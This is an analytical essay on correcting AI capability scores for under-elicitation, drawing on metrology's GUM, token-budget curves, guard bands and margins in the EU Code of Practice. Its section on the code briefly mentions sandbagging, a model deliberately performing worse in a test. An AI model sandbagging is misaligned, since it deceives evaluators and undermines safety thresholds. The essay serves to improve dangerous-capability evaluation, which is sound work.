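When OpenAI published its higher scores in July, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out each company's special settings to keep comparisons fair, according to the news site The Decoder. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both scores, clearly labelled, because they measure different things. The standard setup compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted setup tests a model with the memory features its developer designed for it.

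ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without labelling the setup. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September, a rise of 92 points in under two months. With the standard setup for both, the rise was 55 points, which is still remarkable, but more than a third of the apparent progress came from the change of setup. The earlier scores can't be converted with a single factor, as the old ozone records could, because the effect of the setup differs so much between models.

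OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra leads with the 99.9%. A company wants the highest score it can get when it is selling a model, but it has less reason to look for a high score that would oblige it to add safeguards. A reader should therefore check that both kinds of test used equally strong elicitation.

In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that for its safety documents it tests behaviour, such as responses to requests for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning effort in use, because that reflects most of what users see. It tests capabilities at maximum effort "to get an upper bound", though AISI would call a similar score a lower bound.

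Maximum effort is a sensible choice, but it gives an upper bound only if everything else in the setup is as good as it can be. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard setup, and 96.7% with no reasoning effort when it could keep its hidden state between moves. Treating 62.7% as an upper bound would have been wrong by more than 30 points. It would be more accurate to report a maximum-effort score as the highest score obtained so far.

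Such tests usually lead to yes-or-no decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three versions of the model as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and concludes that none reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Scores that are too low cannot reverse a High classification, though they might hide that the model has reached a higher level. They matter more for self-improvement, where they could leave a capable model without the extra safeguards.

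Reporting results at more than one token budget is the closest that AI testers come to publishing an adjusted score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish the full curve of scores against tokens, describe how they allowed models to submit answers, and compare models only at matching budgets. Readers can then look at low budgets if they are concerned about a small-time criminal and at high budgets if they are concerned about a wealthy state. Chemists do something similar when they report a raw result and its recovery separately.

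A curve still stops at the largest budget tested. An adjusted score in the GUM's sense would be an estimate, with an uncertainty, of what the model could do beyond that point. AISI is working on methods to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation by checking when extra tokens stop helping a model solve new tasks.

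## Whether the four reasons hold for AI capability scores

Papers on AI testing rarely cite the GUM. In *Position*, for example, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that a benchmark score is an inference about a model, but they take their methods from psychometrics, the science of testing people. The case for applying metrology's correction rule to capability scores therefore rests mostly on an analogy that researchers in neither field have examined closely.

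### Whether the rule applies at all

The GUM is mainly about well-defined physical quantities that have essentially one value (JCGM, 2008). A model's capability is not a physical quantity, and it has no single value because scores depend on the token budget. But the GUM also allows for quantities that depend on a parameter such as time, and then the thing to measure is the set of values describing that dependence. If the parameter is the token budget, this set is the curve of scores that McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish. An adjusted score estimates one point on the curve, so the tester has to name the budget and setup it refers to.

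It is less clear whether under-elicitation counts as a recognized significant effect. Testers know that weak elicitation lowers scores, but in a particular test they may not know whether the shortfall is one point or thirty. HealthBench scores hardly changed with an enormous increase in budget, so a tester who routinely added ten points would have introduced an error into a sound result. On a strict reading, the rule does not yet call for a correction, because the tester knows that this kind of effect exists but hasn't shown that it is significant in this test.

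The GUM's treatment of one-sided effects supports a wider reading. The chemist who overshoots a titration subtracts the average of the plausible excesses without having measured any of them. A tester could similarly correct the score of a model that succeeds in 12 of 100 independent attempts at hacking tasks on a small budget. If a well-funded attacker using the model would score 0 to 20 points higher, and every value in that range is equally likely, the correction is +10 points, with a standard uncertainty of 20/√12 = 5.8 points. Combining this in quadrature with the 3.2 points of uncertainty from the limited number of attempts gives an adjusted score of 22% with a standard uncertainty of 6.6 points. If the developer's capability threshold is 20%, the correction moves the score from below the threshold to above it.

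The adjusted score and its uncertainty both depend on the assumed limit of 20 points. The chemist could justify a limit from the size of a drop, but the only hard limit on a score is 100%. If the tester treated every shortfall up to 88 points as equally likely, the adjusted score would be 56% with a standard uncertainty of about 26 points, which is too uncertain to be useful.

The wider reading is therefore better where testers have compared weak and strong elicitation on similar models and tasks, as AISI has for hacking. Without such comparisons, a tester doesn't know enough to make a correction. But even the strict reading doesn't justify reporting only 12% with an uncertainty of 3 points, because an effect that is too poorly understood to correct still makes the result less certain.

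### Cost: the evidence is expensive, the adjustment is not

The factory could estimate its machine's bias cheaply, but applying the correction to thousands of parts was expensive. AI testers can add 10 points to a score with no effort, but finding out whether 10 is the right number can take a great deal of computing and skilled work. They therefore can't use the factory's reason for leaving its readings uncorrected, though they can reasonably argue that stronger elicitation costs too much.

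For short hacking tasks, cost is often not a good reason to leave the bias uncorrected. In AISI's tests with up to 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's main hacking set makes 355 attempts, which would cost about $3,600 at $10 each and only about $21,000 even at $60 each. The tester doesn't have to pay for a second test with the smaller budget, because the record of each long attempt shows whether the model had already succeeded by 2.5 million tokens.

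Long tasks cost much more. AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. If 50 million tokens cost $60, an attempt with 5 billion would cost $6,000 at the same price, and 355 such attempts would cost $2.1 million. Building better scaffolds and fine-tuning the model also take staff time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, says that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. It also says developers should provide enough computing for long runs and repeats.

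Whether a larger test is worth its cost depends on the decision it informs. Let *C* be the cost of the test, *p* the probability that it turns a wrong decision into a right one, and *L* the loss that this avoids. The test pays for itself when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If a wrong decision would cost $10 million, a $21,000 test is worth running if it has more than about a 0.2% chance of preventing one. A $2.1 million test would need a chance above 21%.

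Underestimating or overestimating a capability can be expensive. A developer that misses a dangerous capability may release a model without the safeguards it needs, and a government that overestimates one may interrupt a useful service. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, after a disputed finding about their capabilities. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Access returned about three weeks later, after government researchers had tested the safeguards. No one has published the full cost, but it must have been many times that of a few hundred test runs.

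The cost argument holds when no plausible result would change the decision. If the threshold is 50%, a model that scores 12% stays below it even after adding back the largest shortfall in the example. A model that already scores above the threshold needs the safeguards however much a larger budget would raise its score. Stronger elicitation is worth paying for mainly when the score falls between these two cases, and the tester can then start with a few of the tasks that the model came closest to solving.

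AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget with the lowest *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a hundred attempts at $1 each produce 2 successes, a hundred at $10 produce 40, and a hundred at $60 produce 45. The cost per success is $50, $25 and $133, so a tester using this method would choose the $10 budget and report a score of 40%. This is a sensible way to save money, but an attacker who expects to make thousands of dollars from one break-in would pay $133 for it, so the relevant score for that attacker is at least 45%.

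A tester who can't afford the larger test can still borrow an estimate of the shortfall, at no cost, from someone who has run one on similar models. The estimate will be rough, so the adjusted score needs a wide uncertainty, but lack of money is a poor reason to assume that the shortfall is zero.

### Unreliability: one correction for many models

The strongest of the four reasons for leaving a score uncorrected is that the estimate of its bias may be unreliable, and borrowing an estimate raises that concern. AI testers have no equivalent of the chemist's reference clay, whose lead content was known.

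Models differ in how much accuracy they lose under a tight token limit, even on the same questions. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of six models on reasoning questions with progressively smaller token limits. Qwen3-Next scored 88.0% with 32,000 tokens, 77.3% with 16,000 and 60.2% with 8,000. Two models that normally write longer answers lost accuracy more steeply. The loss depended more on how many tokens a model used without a limit than on how accurate it was. A tester who wants to apply one model's correction to another should therefore check that the two use similar numbers of tokens, which takes only a few attempts without a limit.

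By the earlier rule, a borrowed correction is worth making when it is more than 1.41 times its standard uncertainty. If the shortfall varies between models with a standard deviation *s*, the average from *n* models has an uncertainty of about *s*/√*n* as an estimate for models in general. If the ± figures that McFadyen and colleagues give for their six models are standard deviations between models, the rule gives these minimum gains, in points:

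| Benchmark | Average gain | Spread between models | Minimum if one model had been tested | Minimum with six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 6.0 |
| TerminalBench | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| HealthBench | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

On all four of these benchmarks, an average-sized gain would justify correcting another model's score if it were averaged over six models, but not if it were seen in only one. A 0.3-point correction would still be too small to bother with. Whether a correction is justified therefore depends on how many comparable models someone has tested and how much they differ.

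Even a justified correction may reduce the error only modestly. On FrontierMath, by the same arithmetic, adding the six models' average shortfall to a seventh model's score would cut the typical error due to the shortfall from about 15 points to 12. Most of the remaining error comes from differences between models, and only testing the seventh model itself can reduce that part.

This calculation assumes that the seventh model is like the earlier ones. Newer models usually gain more from a larger budget, so an average from older ones is probably too small. A correction that is too small still improves the score, because any correction less than twice the true shortfall brings the score closer to the right value. If the new model's shortfall is 25 points, adding 11.7 leaves an error of 13.3. The correction makes the score worse only if the true shortfall is below about 5.9 points. That could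 happen if the new model is already close to the top of the scale, or if its developer has built the missing improvement into the standard setup.

Partial correction also works differently here. The operator of the factory machine reduced an unreliable estimate towards zero, because experience showed that such machines read high as often as low. Elicitation shortfalls are almost never negative, so the sensible starting point is the average for similar models. Suppose similar models gain *m* points on average, with a standard deviation *s* between them, and a short trial on the new model gives a gain *d* with a standard uncertainty *u*. If both distributions are roughly normal, the best estimate of the shortfall is

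*w d* + (1 − *w*) *m*, where *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *u*²).

Suppose *m* is 12 points, *s* is 11, and a trial on a few tasks gives a gain of 25 points with a standard uncertainty of 10. Then *w* is 0.55, and the estimate is 19 points with a standard uncertainty of about 7. If the trial had shown no gain, the estimate would still be 5 points. An imprecise trial is therefore a reason to rely more on experience with other models, and it leads to a correction of zero only if those models gained nothing either.

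Such a calculation should not be trusted too far, since the 2000 census correction also looked reliable until the Census Bureau found millions of duplicates. The Bureau could not hold the census again, but anyone who doubts the 19 points can check them by paying for longer runs, as long as the developer keeps the model available. There are no data on the part of the shortfall that comes from better future elicitation, because no one can test a method that nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, the Bureau had no direct data on people whom both the census and the survey missed. An adjusted score should therefore refer to a budget and setup that somebody could actually try, instead of the best that anyone could ever get out of the model.

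### Definition: a score for one particular setup

A tester can avoid elicitation bias by defining the quantity as "the success rate with this scaffold and 2.5 million tokens", just as defining the quantity as ether-extractable fat avoids method bias.

Riegler and colleagues provide the best support for this view. They argue that hacking capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. They cite research in which changing only the software around a model moved its pass rate over a roughly fourfold range. If a model has no capability apart from some setup, it has no "true" score that a reported score could fall short of.

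But even if every capability belongs to a whole system, someone still has to choose the right system to measure. A developer that worries about a criminal group needs to know what the model can do with that group's tools, and a score from a simpler setup can be a very poor estimate of that. Riegler and colleagues accept this and treat a developer's own score as a lower bound, because somebody with a better scaffold or more computing power may exceed it.

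The EU code of practice settles the choice fairly clearly. Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter tells developers to use elicitation that is at least state of the art, so as to reduce two risks. One is under-elicitation, and the other is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse in a test. Developers can do this by changing the computing budget, scaffolding, tools and prompts, and by fine-tuning. At a minimum, their elicitation must match two things:

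- what the people likely to misuse the model could do, in the risk scenario under consideration
- the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools in products planned for it or already built on similar models.

Under this standard, a small fixed budget defines the right quantity only if the relevant attacker also has a small budget. The two requirements can also call for different setups. For example, a company might plan to sell a model as a customer-service assistant with no command line, while the hackers in its risk scenario would give the model one.

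A weakness of the appendix is that developers write the risk scenarios themselves. A developer that describes its attacker as an amateur with a $20 subscription can meet the standard with much less elicitation than one that describes a state intelligence agency. But the code requires developers to report how they elicited the model, so a regulator can at least see which attacker they assumed.

Developers can also put the score and the limit on the same scale, which is the first test of a legitimate method-defined quantity. The code lets them define their own risk tiers in terms of capabilities, as long as the tiers are measurable. A developer could set one at "20% with our standard scaffold and 2.5 million tokens". This resembles the treatment target for HbA1c, except that large trials supported that target. No comparable study links a score from a small token budget to the harm attackers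 can do, and any link would weaken over time as models became better at using larger budgets.

Even where the definition is legitimate, a low score may still need correcting. Suppose the standard setup would give 15% if it worked properly, but a software bug ends some attempts early and the result is 12%. The 3-point shortfall is equivalent to a laboratory's bias, and the tester has to correct it whatever the definition. The code also calls for enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

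Jo and Wilson's proposal is for evaluators to state a *theory of capability*, an explicit account of what a score means and how it arises from the model's abilities. Many benchmarks report average accuracy, which implicitly treats the result as a true score plus random error. They suggest a more realistic version for AI, in which the result on question *i* is

φᵢ = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + … + εᵢ.

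Here θᵢ is the capability the evaluator wants to know and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts caused by the question's wording *x*ᵢ, the model's settings *h* and the surrounding context *c*. The dots stand for other influences.

The token budget can be treated as one of the settings. If the evaluator defines θᵢ as success with a fixed budget, the budget's effect *r* is zero by definition. If θᵢ means success with an attacker's budget, *r* is usually negative when the test budget is smaller. Jo and Wilson assume that the shifts caused by wording average to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. An evaluator can't assume the same of small budgets, because running out of tokens rarely helps a model. So, as in the GUM, someone must either correct for the shift or include it in the definition.

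The choice of theory matters even before elicitation is considered. In Jo and Wilson's experiment, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but a method that accounts for question difficulty gave a lower estimate of its ability on the task with easier questions. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators state what a higher score means and which influences they held fixed. For their own experiment, they report keeping the models' settings constant and using no reasoning or repeated sampling.

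A card like this would make disputes easier to settle. The June 2026 dispute was largely about a missing baseline. Anthropic understood the complaint to be about a prompt that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws, and replied that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. Each side could be right, because no one had agreed whether to count everything the model could do or only what it added to existing tools. But a card doesn't make a score suitable for a decision about a different setup. If a tester writes "2.5 million tokens" on the card, an official worried about an attacker with 50 million can see the mismatch, but the tester still has to estimate how much difference it makes.

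### Convention: ranking models and checking a threshold

A fixed setup is also useful for comparing models. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks are tools for quick engineering work, where a simple, standard number is worth some vagueness about its meaning. They don't call such benchmarks illegitimate, but they want the assumptions stated when people use the scores for other purposes.

An example in the GUM supports the convention. A laboratory can calibrate a voltage standard against a reference based on an internationally agreed constant, whose true value is slightly uncertain. If the laboratory reports the voltage in terms of the agreed constant, the relative uncertainty is 2 parts in 100 million. If it reports the voltage in volts, the uncertainty is twenty times larger because it includes the uncertainty of the constant. JCGM explains that the first result is in effect a ratio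 to the agreed standard. Laboratories that use the same constant can compare their voltages very precisely without knowing the exact values in volts.

Similarly, a ranking depends only on the differences between scores. If every model had the same shortfall, those differences would be correct without adjustment. Adjusting each score separately could even make the ranking worse. If each adjustment had an independent standard uncertainty of 7 points, the difference between two adjusted scores would have a standard uncertainty of about 10 points.

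Unfortunately, models don't share one shortfall as the ozone monitors shared one wrong constant. An invented example shows what can go wrong:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the fixed small budget | 30% | 30% |
| Score with the attacker's setup | 38% | 50% |
| Shortfall | 8 points | 20 points |

The two models score the same in the fixed setup, but the newer one scores 12 points higher than the older one when the attacker uses them. The fixed setup understates the older model's score by 8 points and the newer model's by 20, so comparing the two cancels only 8 points of the newer model's shortfall. McFadyen and colleagues make the general point that a shared setup doesn't guarantee full elicitation.

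The budget also affects trends. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking. To check how much this depended on individual models, it left out each one in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. With the larger budget, the doubling time was about 2.9 months, well outside that range.

The difference matters for one of the EU code's exemptions. A developer doesn't need to have outside experts test a new model if it counts as "similarly safe" to a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. In the example, the newer model would meet this condition on its small-budget score despite being much more capable in an attacker's hands. To prevent this, the code applies its general testing rules to these benchmarks, including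 the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. It also requires a wide safety margin for measurement errors.

Uncorrected bias matters more when checking a single model against a threshold than when ranking models. If the threshold is 40% and concerns what an attacker could achieve, both models in the example appear to be below it, but the newer one is actually above it. Even a bias shared by every model would affect the result in full, because the threshold has no matching bias to cancel it.

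The case for convention is therefore good for a public ranking of models from about the same period, especially when the gaps between scores are large. It is weaker for tracking progress over several years. It fails for a threshold unless whoever set the threshold used the same setup and allowed for what stronger elicitation would add. So a government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous should look at the results with larger budgets.

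### Objections to the adjustment itself

One objection that has little to do with factories or chemistry is that adjusting a score can make it look more precise than it is. Readers may think a test measured "22%", when half of the 10-point adjustment could easily be wrong.

The unadjusted figure is worse in this respect. A report of 12% with a standard uncertainty of 3.2 points implies that the right answer probably lies between about 6% and 18%. But if shortfalls of 0 to 20 points are equally likely, that interval has only about a one-in-three chance of containing the score an attacker would get. The interval around the adjusted score, from about 9% to 35%, has about a 97% chance. It is wider because it includes uncertainty about the size of the shortfall, which is the main source of doubt.

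Purely statistical uncertainties are also rougher than they look. According to the GUM, a standard deviation estimated from five readings is uncertain by 36%, and one from ten readings by 24%. Testers who adjust a score could show that the result is rough by rounding it, for instance to "about 20%, and quite possibly 30%".

A more serious objection is that a developer could tune the adjustment to keep the score below the threshold. In the example, where the threshold is 20%, assuming shortfalls of up to 20 points gives an adjusted score of 22%, while assuming a maximum of 10 points gives 17%. If crossing the threshold would delay a profitable release, the developer has a strong reason to prefer the second assumption and could probably find an argument for it.

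Refusing to adjust doesn't remove that temptation, though. The company also chooses the budget, the scaffold and when to stop improving the prompts, and it gains more from an unadjusted 12% than from an adjusted 17%. Weak elicitation is also harder for an outsider to notice than a low number in a published calculation. The remedy is to decide how to adjust the score before running the test, take the range from gains that others have measured, and publish the raw score beside the adjusted one. Corrections that lower a score, such as those for leaked questions, need the closest scrutiny when they take a model below a threshold.

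JCGM warns that the value of a stated uncertainty depends on the understanding, critical analysis and integrity of the people who evaluate it. The EU code relies partly on outsiders. It generally requires independent tests and asks developers to show regulators at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Riegler and colleagues want independent testers to have the resources to try elicitation methods that the developer didn't use. Where a developer chooses its own adjustment and nobody else can test the model, readers should give more weight to the raw score and the description of the setup.

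The last objection is that an adjusted score mixes evidence with judgement. The 12% came from a test, while the 10 points came partly from someone's opinion of how similar two models are. A critic might prefer to publish the 12% as a lower bound, with the elicitation conditions, as Riegler and colleagues recommend for developers.

The GUM allows a value that goes into a result to come from "judgement based on experience", as well as from single or repeated observations. Under the GUM, such judgements should rest on comparatively reliable information, which rules out a correction that isn't based on measured gains. The critic is also right that the measured score and the correction should remain separable, so that a reader who disagrees with the 10 points can remove them.

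But publishing only the lower bound leaves someone else to estimate the real figure. If the lower bound is 12%, the real figure could be 13% or 60%. An official deciding whether the model is below a 20% threshold must guess which is closer, and usually knows much less about the test than the person who ran it.

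## Allowing for under-elicitation in the score, the interval or the threshold

An official who has only a lower bound knows that safeguards must allow for more capability than the test found, but can't be certain how much more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats this as a general limit of capability testing. Someone still has to choose an allowance and decide where to apply it. The tester can run a stronger test, correct the score, or keep the score and shift its interval. Or the official can accept the score and set a safety margin below the threshold.

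Suppose a model succeeds in 144 of 277 independent attempts at hacking tasks. Its score is 52%, with a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points from the limited number of attempts. The developer has to add safeguards if a well-funded attacker using the model would succeed at least 60% of the time. Based on tests of similar models, the tester judges that the score falls short of such an attacker's success rate by between 0 and 20 points, with every value in that range equally likely.

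With no allowance for the shortfall, the interval runs from 46% to 58%. All of it lies below the threshold, so the developer would add no safeguards.

### Four ways to treat a score of 52%

To correct the score, the tester adds the average shortfall of 10 points and reports 62%. The standard uncertainty is √(3² + 20²/12) = 6.5 points, and doubling it gives an interval from 49% to 75%. The model crosses the threshold if the shortfall is more than 8 points. The shortfall is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so the chance of this is about 60%.

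(Doubling the standard uncertainty is slightly too generous here. JCGM warns that the usual method can go wrong when most of the uncertainty comes from a range with fixed ends, and suggests combining the two distributions directly. This gives a 95% interval from 50% to 74%.)

The tester could instead leave the score at 52% and report it with an interval of +23/−3 points, shifting the interval as Phillips and colleagues do for an uncorrected machine. The limits are still 49% and 75%, so the choice makes no difference to anyone who uses the whole interval. But people tend to repeat the main figure without its interval, and 52% sounds safe against a threshold of 60%.

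The official could also leave the score and its interval unchanged and lower the threshold by 10 points, to 50%. The model is then 2 points over the threshold, as it was when the tester corrected the score.

| Treatment | Score | Interval | Threshold | Score minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 52% | 46–58% | 60% | −8 |
| Score corrected | 62% | 49–75% | 60% | +2 |
| Interval shifted | 52% | 49–75% | 60% | −8, though the middle of the interval is at +2 |
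| Threshold lowered | 52% | 46–58% | 50% | +2 |
| Score corrected and threshold lowered | 62% | 49–75% | 50% | +12 |

The last row counts the shortfall twice. This could easily happen by accident, because the tester and the official are usually different people. The tester corrects the score without making this clear, and the official, who has heard that AI scores run low, also lowers the threshold. A model that scored 42% would then be reported as 52% against a lowered threshold of 50% and need safeguards, although its chance of being above 60% is only about 12%. Adding safeguards at a 12% chance may be wise, but nobody decided to do so here.

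Testing again replaces some of the judgement with evidence. Suppose the tester raises the token budget, improves the scaffold and gets a score of 61%. If the remaining shortfall is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5 points, the chance that the model is over the threshold rises to about 85%. If the new score were 55%, the chance would fall to about 23%. The tester has to reduce the correction after the stronger test, because adding the original 10 points to 61% would count the gain from better elicitation twice.

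When a stronger test isn't feasible, correcting the score is usually better than lowering the threshold. The two methods lead to the same decisions only if every model has the same expected shortfall. Suppose another developer tests its model thoroughly, also gets 52%, and has good evidence that the remaining shortfall is at most 4 points. That model has about a 3% chance of being above 60%, yet it would fail a threshold lowered to 50%.

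A lowered threshold also gives developers an incentive to test weakly. A developer whose model scores 48% on a small budget passes, and a larger budget could only turn that pass into a fail. When the allowance is added to the score instead, better testing raises the measured score but also reduces the correction.

A regulator can set a lowered threshold in advance, so developers can't adjust it to suit their results. A regulator could keep that advantage by publishing a standard correction for each level of elicitation, such as 10 points for a test with 2.5 million tokens per task and 3 points for one with 50 million. Developers would then have a reason to test with the larger budget. The regulator would need to update the figures often, since newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens.

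### How far the verdict depends on judgement

The upper limit of 20 points decides the outcome in this example. The table keeps the score at 52% and changes only the largest shortfall that the tester considers plausible:

| Largest plausible shortfall | Corrected score | Interval | Chance of being above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 52% | 46–58% | 0.4% |
| 5 points | 54.5% | 48–61% | 5% |
| 10 points | 57% | 49–65% | 24% |
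| 15 points | 59.5% | 49–70% | 47% |
| 20 points | 62% | 49–75% | 60% |
| 30 points | 67% | 49–85% | 73% |

The corrected score reaches the threshold if the largest plausible shortfall is set at 16 points or more. One competent tester could easily set it at 12 and another at 20, and they would reach opposite verdicts from the same 277 attempts.

The shape of the distribution matters too. If small shortfalls are more likely than large ones, with the probability falling linearly from a peak at 0 to zero at 20 points, the average shortfall is 6.7 points. The corrected score is then 58.7%, and the chance of being above the threshold drops from 60% to 38%. Shape made little difference in the chemist's titration because the whole correction was a fraction of a drop, but here the correction is larger than the gap between the score and the threshold.

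Reporting only the 52% doesn't avoid the judgement, because comparing it with the threshold amounts to choosing the first row of the table. It is better to publish the turning point of 16 points along with the corrected score. An official can then ask whether a shortfall of more than 16 points is plausible for this model, which is easier to discuss with outside experts than whether the model is "safe".

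### Uncertainty is not a safety margin

The GUM supports putting the correction in the score, but it does not set a safety margin. Under clause 1.4, the guide does not cover how people use an uncertainty once they have evaluated it, for example to decide whether "a certain course of action may be safely undertaken". It leaves such uses to other standards. This fits the GUM's objection to "safe" uncertainties, since a tester who widens an interval out of caution makes part of the official's decision without telling them.

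A separate guide, JCGM 106:2012, covers how to decide whether a measured item meets a specification. Its main tool is the *guard band*, a gap between the specified limit and the limit an inspector applies to the results. The gap is often equal to the expanded uncertainty. The factory used a guard band when it narrowed its acceptance limits for 100 mm parts from 42.4 to 31.8 µm. A guard band can also loosen the limit in the seller's favour, as when EU inspectors reject a lettuce only if its pesticide reading exceeds the specified limit by more than the uncertainty.

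A guard band deals with the spread of possible errors and assumes that someone has already corrected the bias. If errors are normally distributed with an average of zero, a result that is one expanded uncertainty below the limit (with a coverage factor of 2) has about a 2% chance of really being above it. An uncorrected bias makes that figure meaningless. The next table applies several rules to the AI example and gives the highest score from the original test that would pass each one:

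| Rule | Highest original score that passes | Chance that a model with this score is above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the original score with 60% | 60% | 94% |
| Guard band of 6 points, for sampling error only | 54% | 70% |
| Correct by 10 points | 50% | 50% |
| Correct by 10 points and lower the threshold by 10 | 40% | 6% |
| Correct by 10 points, with a guard band of 13 points | 37% | 1% |

An official who used the 6-point guard band would expect to be wrong about 2% of the time for a model that only just passes. The actual error rate is 70%, because the guard band allows for luck in the 277 attempts but not for the weak elicitation.

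How large the margin should be depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Let *A* be the cost of adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, and *M* the cost of leaving them off one that does. If *p* is the chance that the model is over the threshold, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the official should act when *p* is above 50%, which means an original score above 50%. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as imposing an unnecessary safeguard, the official should act when *p* is above 10%, which means an original score above about 41%.

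That is 19 points below the threshold. The first 10 points allow for the average shortfall, and the tester should justify them with evidence about elicitation. The other 9 are there because one kind of error is worse than the other, and whoever is responsible for the decision should justify those. If the official announced only a "19-point margin", a later reader who learned that the shortfall was really 4 points wouldn't know how much of the margin to remove.

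The GUM does allow the interval to change when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Clause G.5.3 treats symmetric intervals as usually convenient except in that case, and gives as the alternative an interval that leaves the same probability outside each end. In the version of the example where small shortfalls are more likely, the estimate is 58.7% and that interval runs from 49% to 70%, about 10 points down and 12 points up. To calculate it, the tester needs the whole distribution of the shortfall, not just its average and standard deviation.

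An official worried only about dangerous capability may care only about the upper end of the interval. In the original example, the tester could report a 95% chance that the attacker's success rate is below about 72%. This is a fair way to draw attention to the more serious error, underestimating the capability, provided the tester leaves the estimate at 62%.

### Testing whether a capability is absent

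*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) approaches the threshold through statistical testing. The paper argues that current practice easily shows that a model can do something, but rarely shows rigorously that it can't.

Their test checks whether the model's true success rate *p* is below a safety threshold *p*₀, given *k* successes in *n* independent trials. The tester first assumes that the rate is at least *p*₀, and rejects this only if *k* or fewer successes would then be very unlikely.

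For a dangerous capability, *p*₀ may be very low. If it is 1% and the tester wants no more than a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the capability absent, the tester needs 299 trials without a success, because 0.99ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 299. A hundred failures in a row would rule out only rates above about 3%.

Even 299 trials may be too few to show that a safe model is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, the chance of no successes in 299 trials is only 22%. Statisticians call such a test *underpowered*, because it will usually fail to confirm that the rate is below the threshold when it is. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

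They also derive a sequential version, in which the tester checks the results during testing and stops once the results are clear enough. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing many capabilities at once requires more trials for each, because every test is another chance to make a mistake. With the simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, a tester checking ten capabilities divides the 5% by ten and needs 528 trials without a success for each capability.

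The test accounts only for sampling error, because *p* is the success rate in the tester's setup. In the example with 277 attempts, a model with a true rate of 60% would succeed 144 times or fewer only about 0.4% of the time. The tester would therefore conclude with great confidence that the model is below the threshold. That is correct for the tester's setup, but there is about a 60% chance that the attacker's success rate is above 60%.

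Low thresholds have the same problem. If a model succeeds in 0.1% of trials with the tester's scaffold and 3% with an attacker's, a tester who runs 299 trials will see no successes about three quarters of the time and will declare the capability absent.

A tester could allow for both kinds of error by subtracting the largest plausible shortfall from *p*₀. In the 60% example, the tester would check whether the rate in their setup is below 40%. With 277 attempts, only models that score about 35% or less would pass. This test is strict because it treats every model as if it had that shortfall, but it would suit an official who needs strong evidence that a capability is absent.

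### Margins in the EU code and company frameworks

Measure 4.1 in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible weaknesses in the assessment, and the measure names under-elicitation as an example. It must also cover improvements in the model after the assessment and the chance that safeguards fail.

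The code gives no figure for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" for the risk. That is reasonable for rules covering everything from hacking to biological weapons, but it leaves one margin to cover several unrelated problems. A developer that stays 10 points below a limit might intend all 10 to allow for under-elicitation, or might already need them for improvements expected over the next six months.

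A developer could also allow for the same shortfall twice. Appendix 3.2 already requires strong elicitation, so a developer that follows it should need a smaller margin than one that tests with a small budget. Under Measure 7.2, developers must give details of their margins in the report they send to the EU's AI Office. The office could then ask how many points are for the shortfall and whether the score already includes them.

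Measure 4.1's other example of a weakness is the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which suggests a way to choose the allowance for under-elicitation. A developer could keep retesting its older models as elicitation improves. Suppose five of them gained 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 points. The average gain is 12 points, and the standard uncertainty for the next model, allowing for the small sample, is about 5.2 points. A new model that scored 52% would have a corrected score of 64%, with a standard uncertainty of 6 points. The developer's record would replace the tester's guess of 0 to 20 points, but the correction would be too small if newer models gain more than older ones did.

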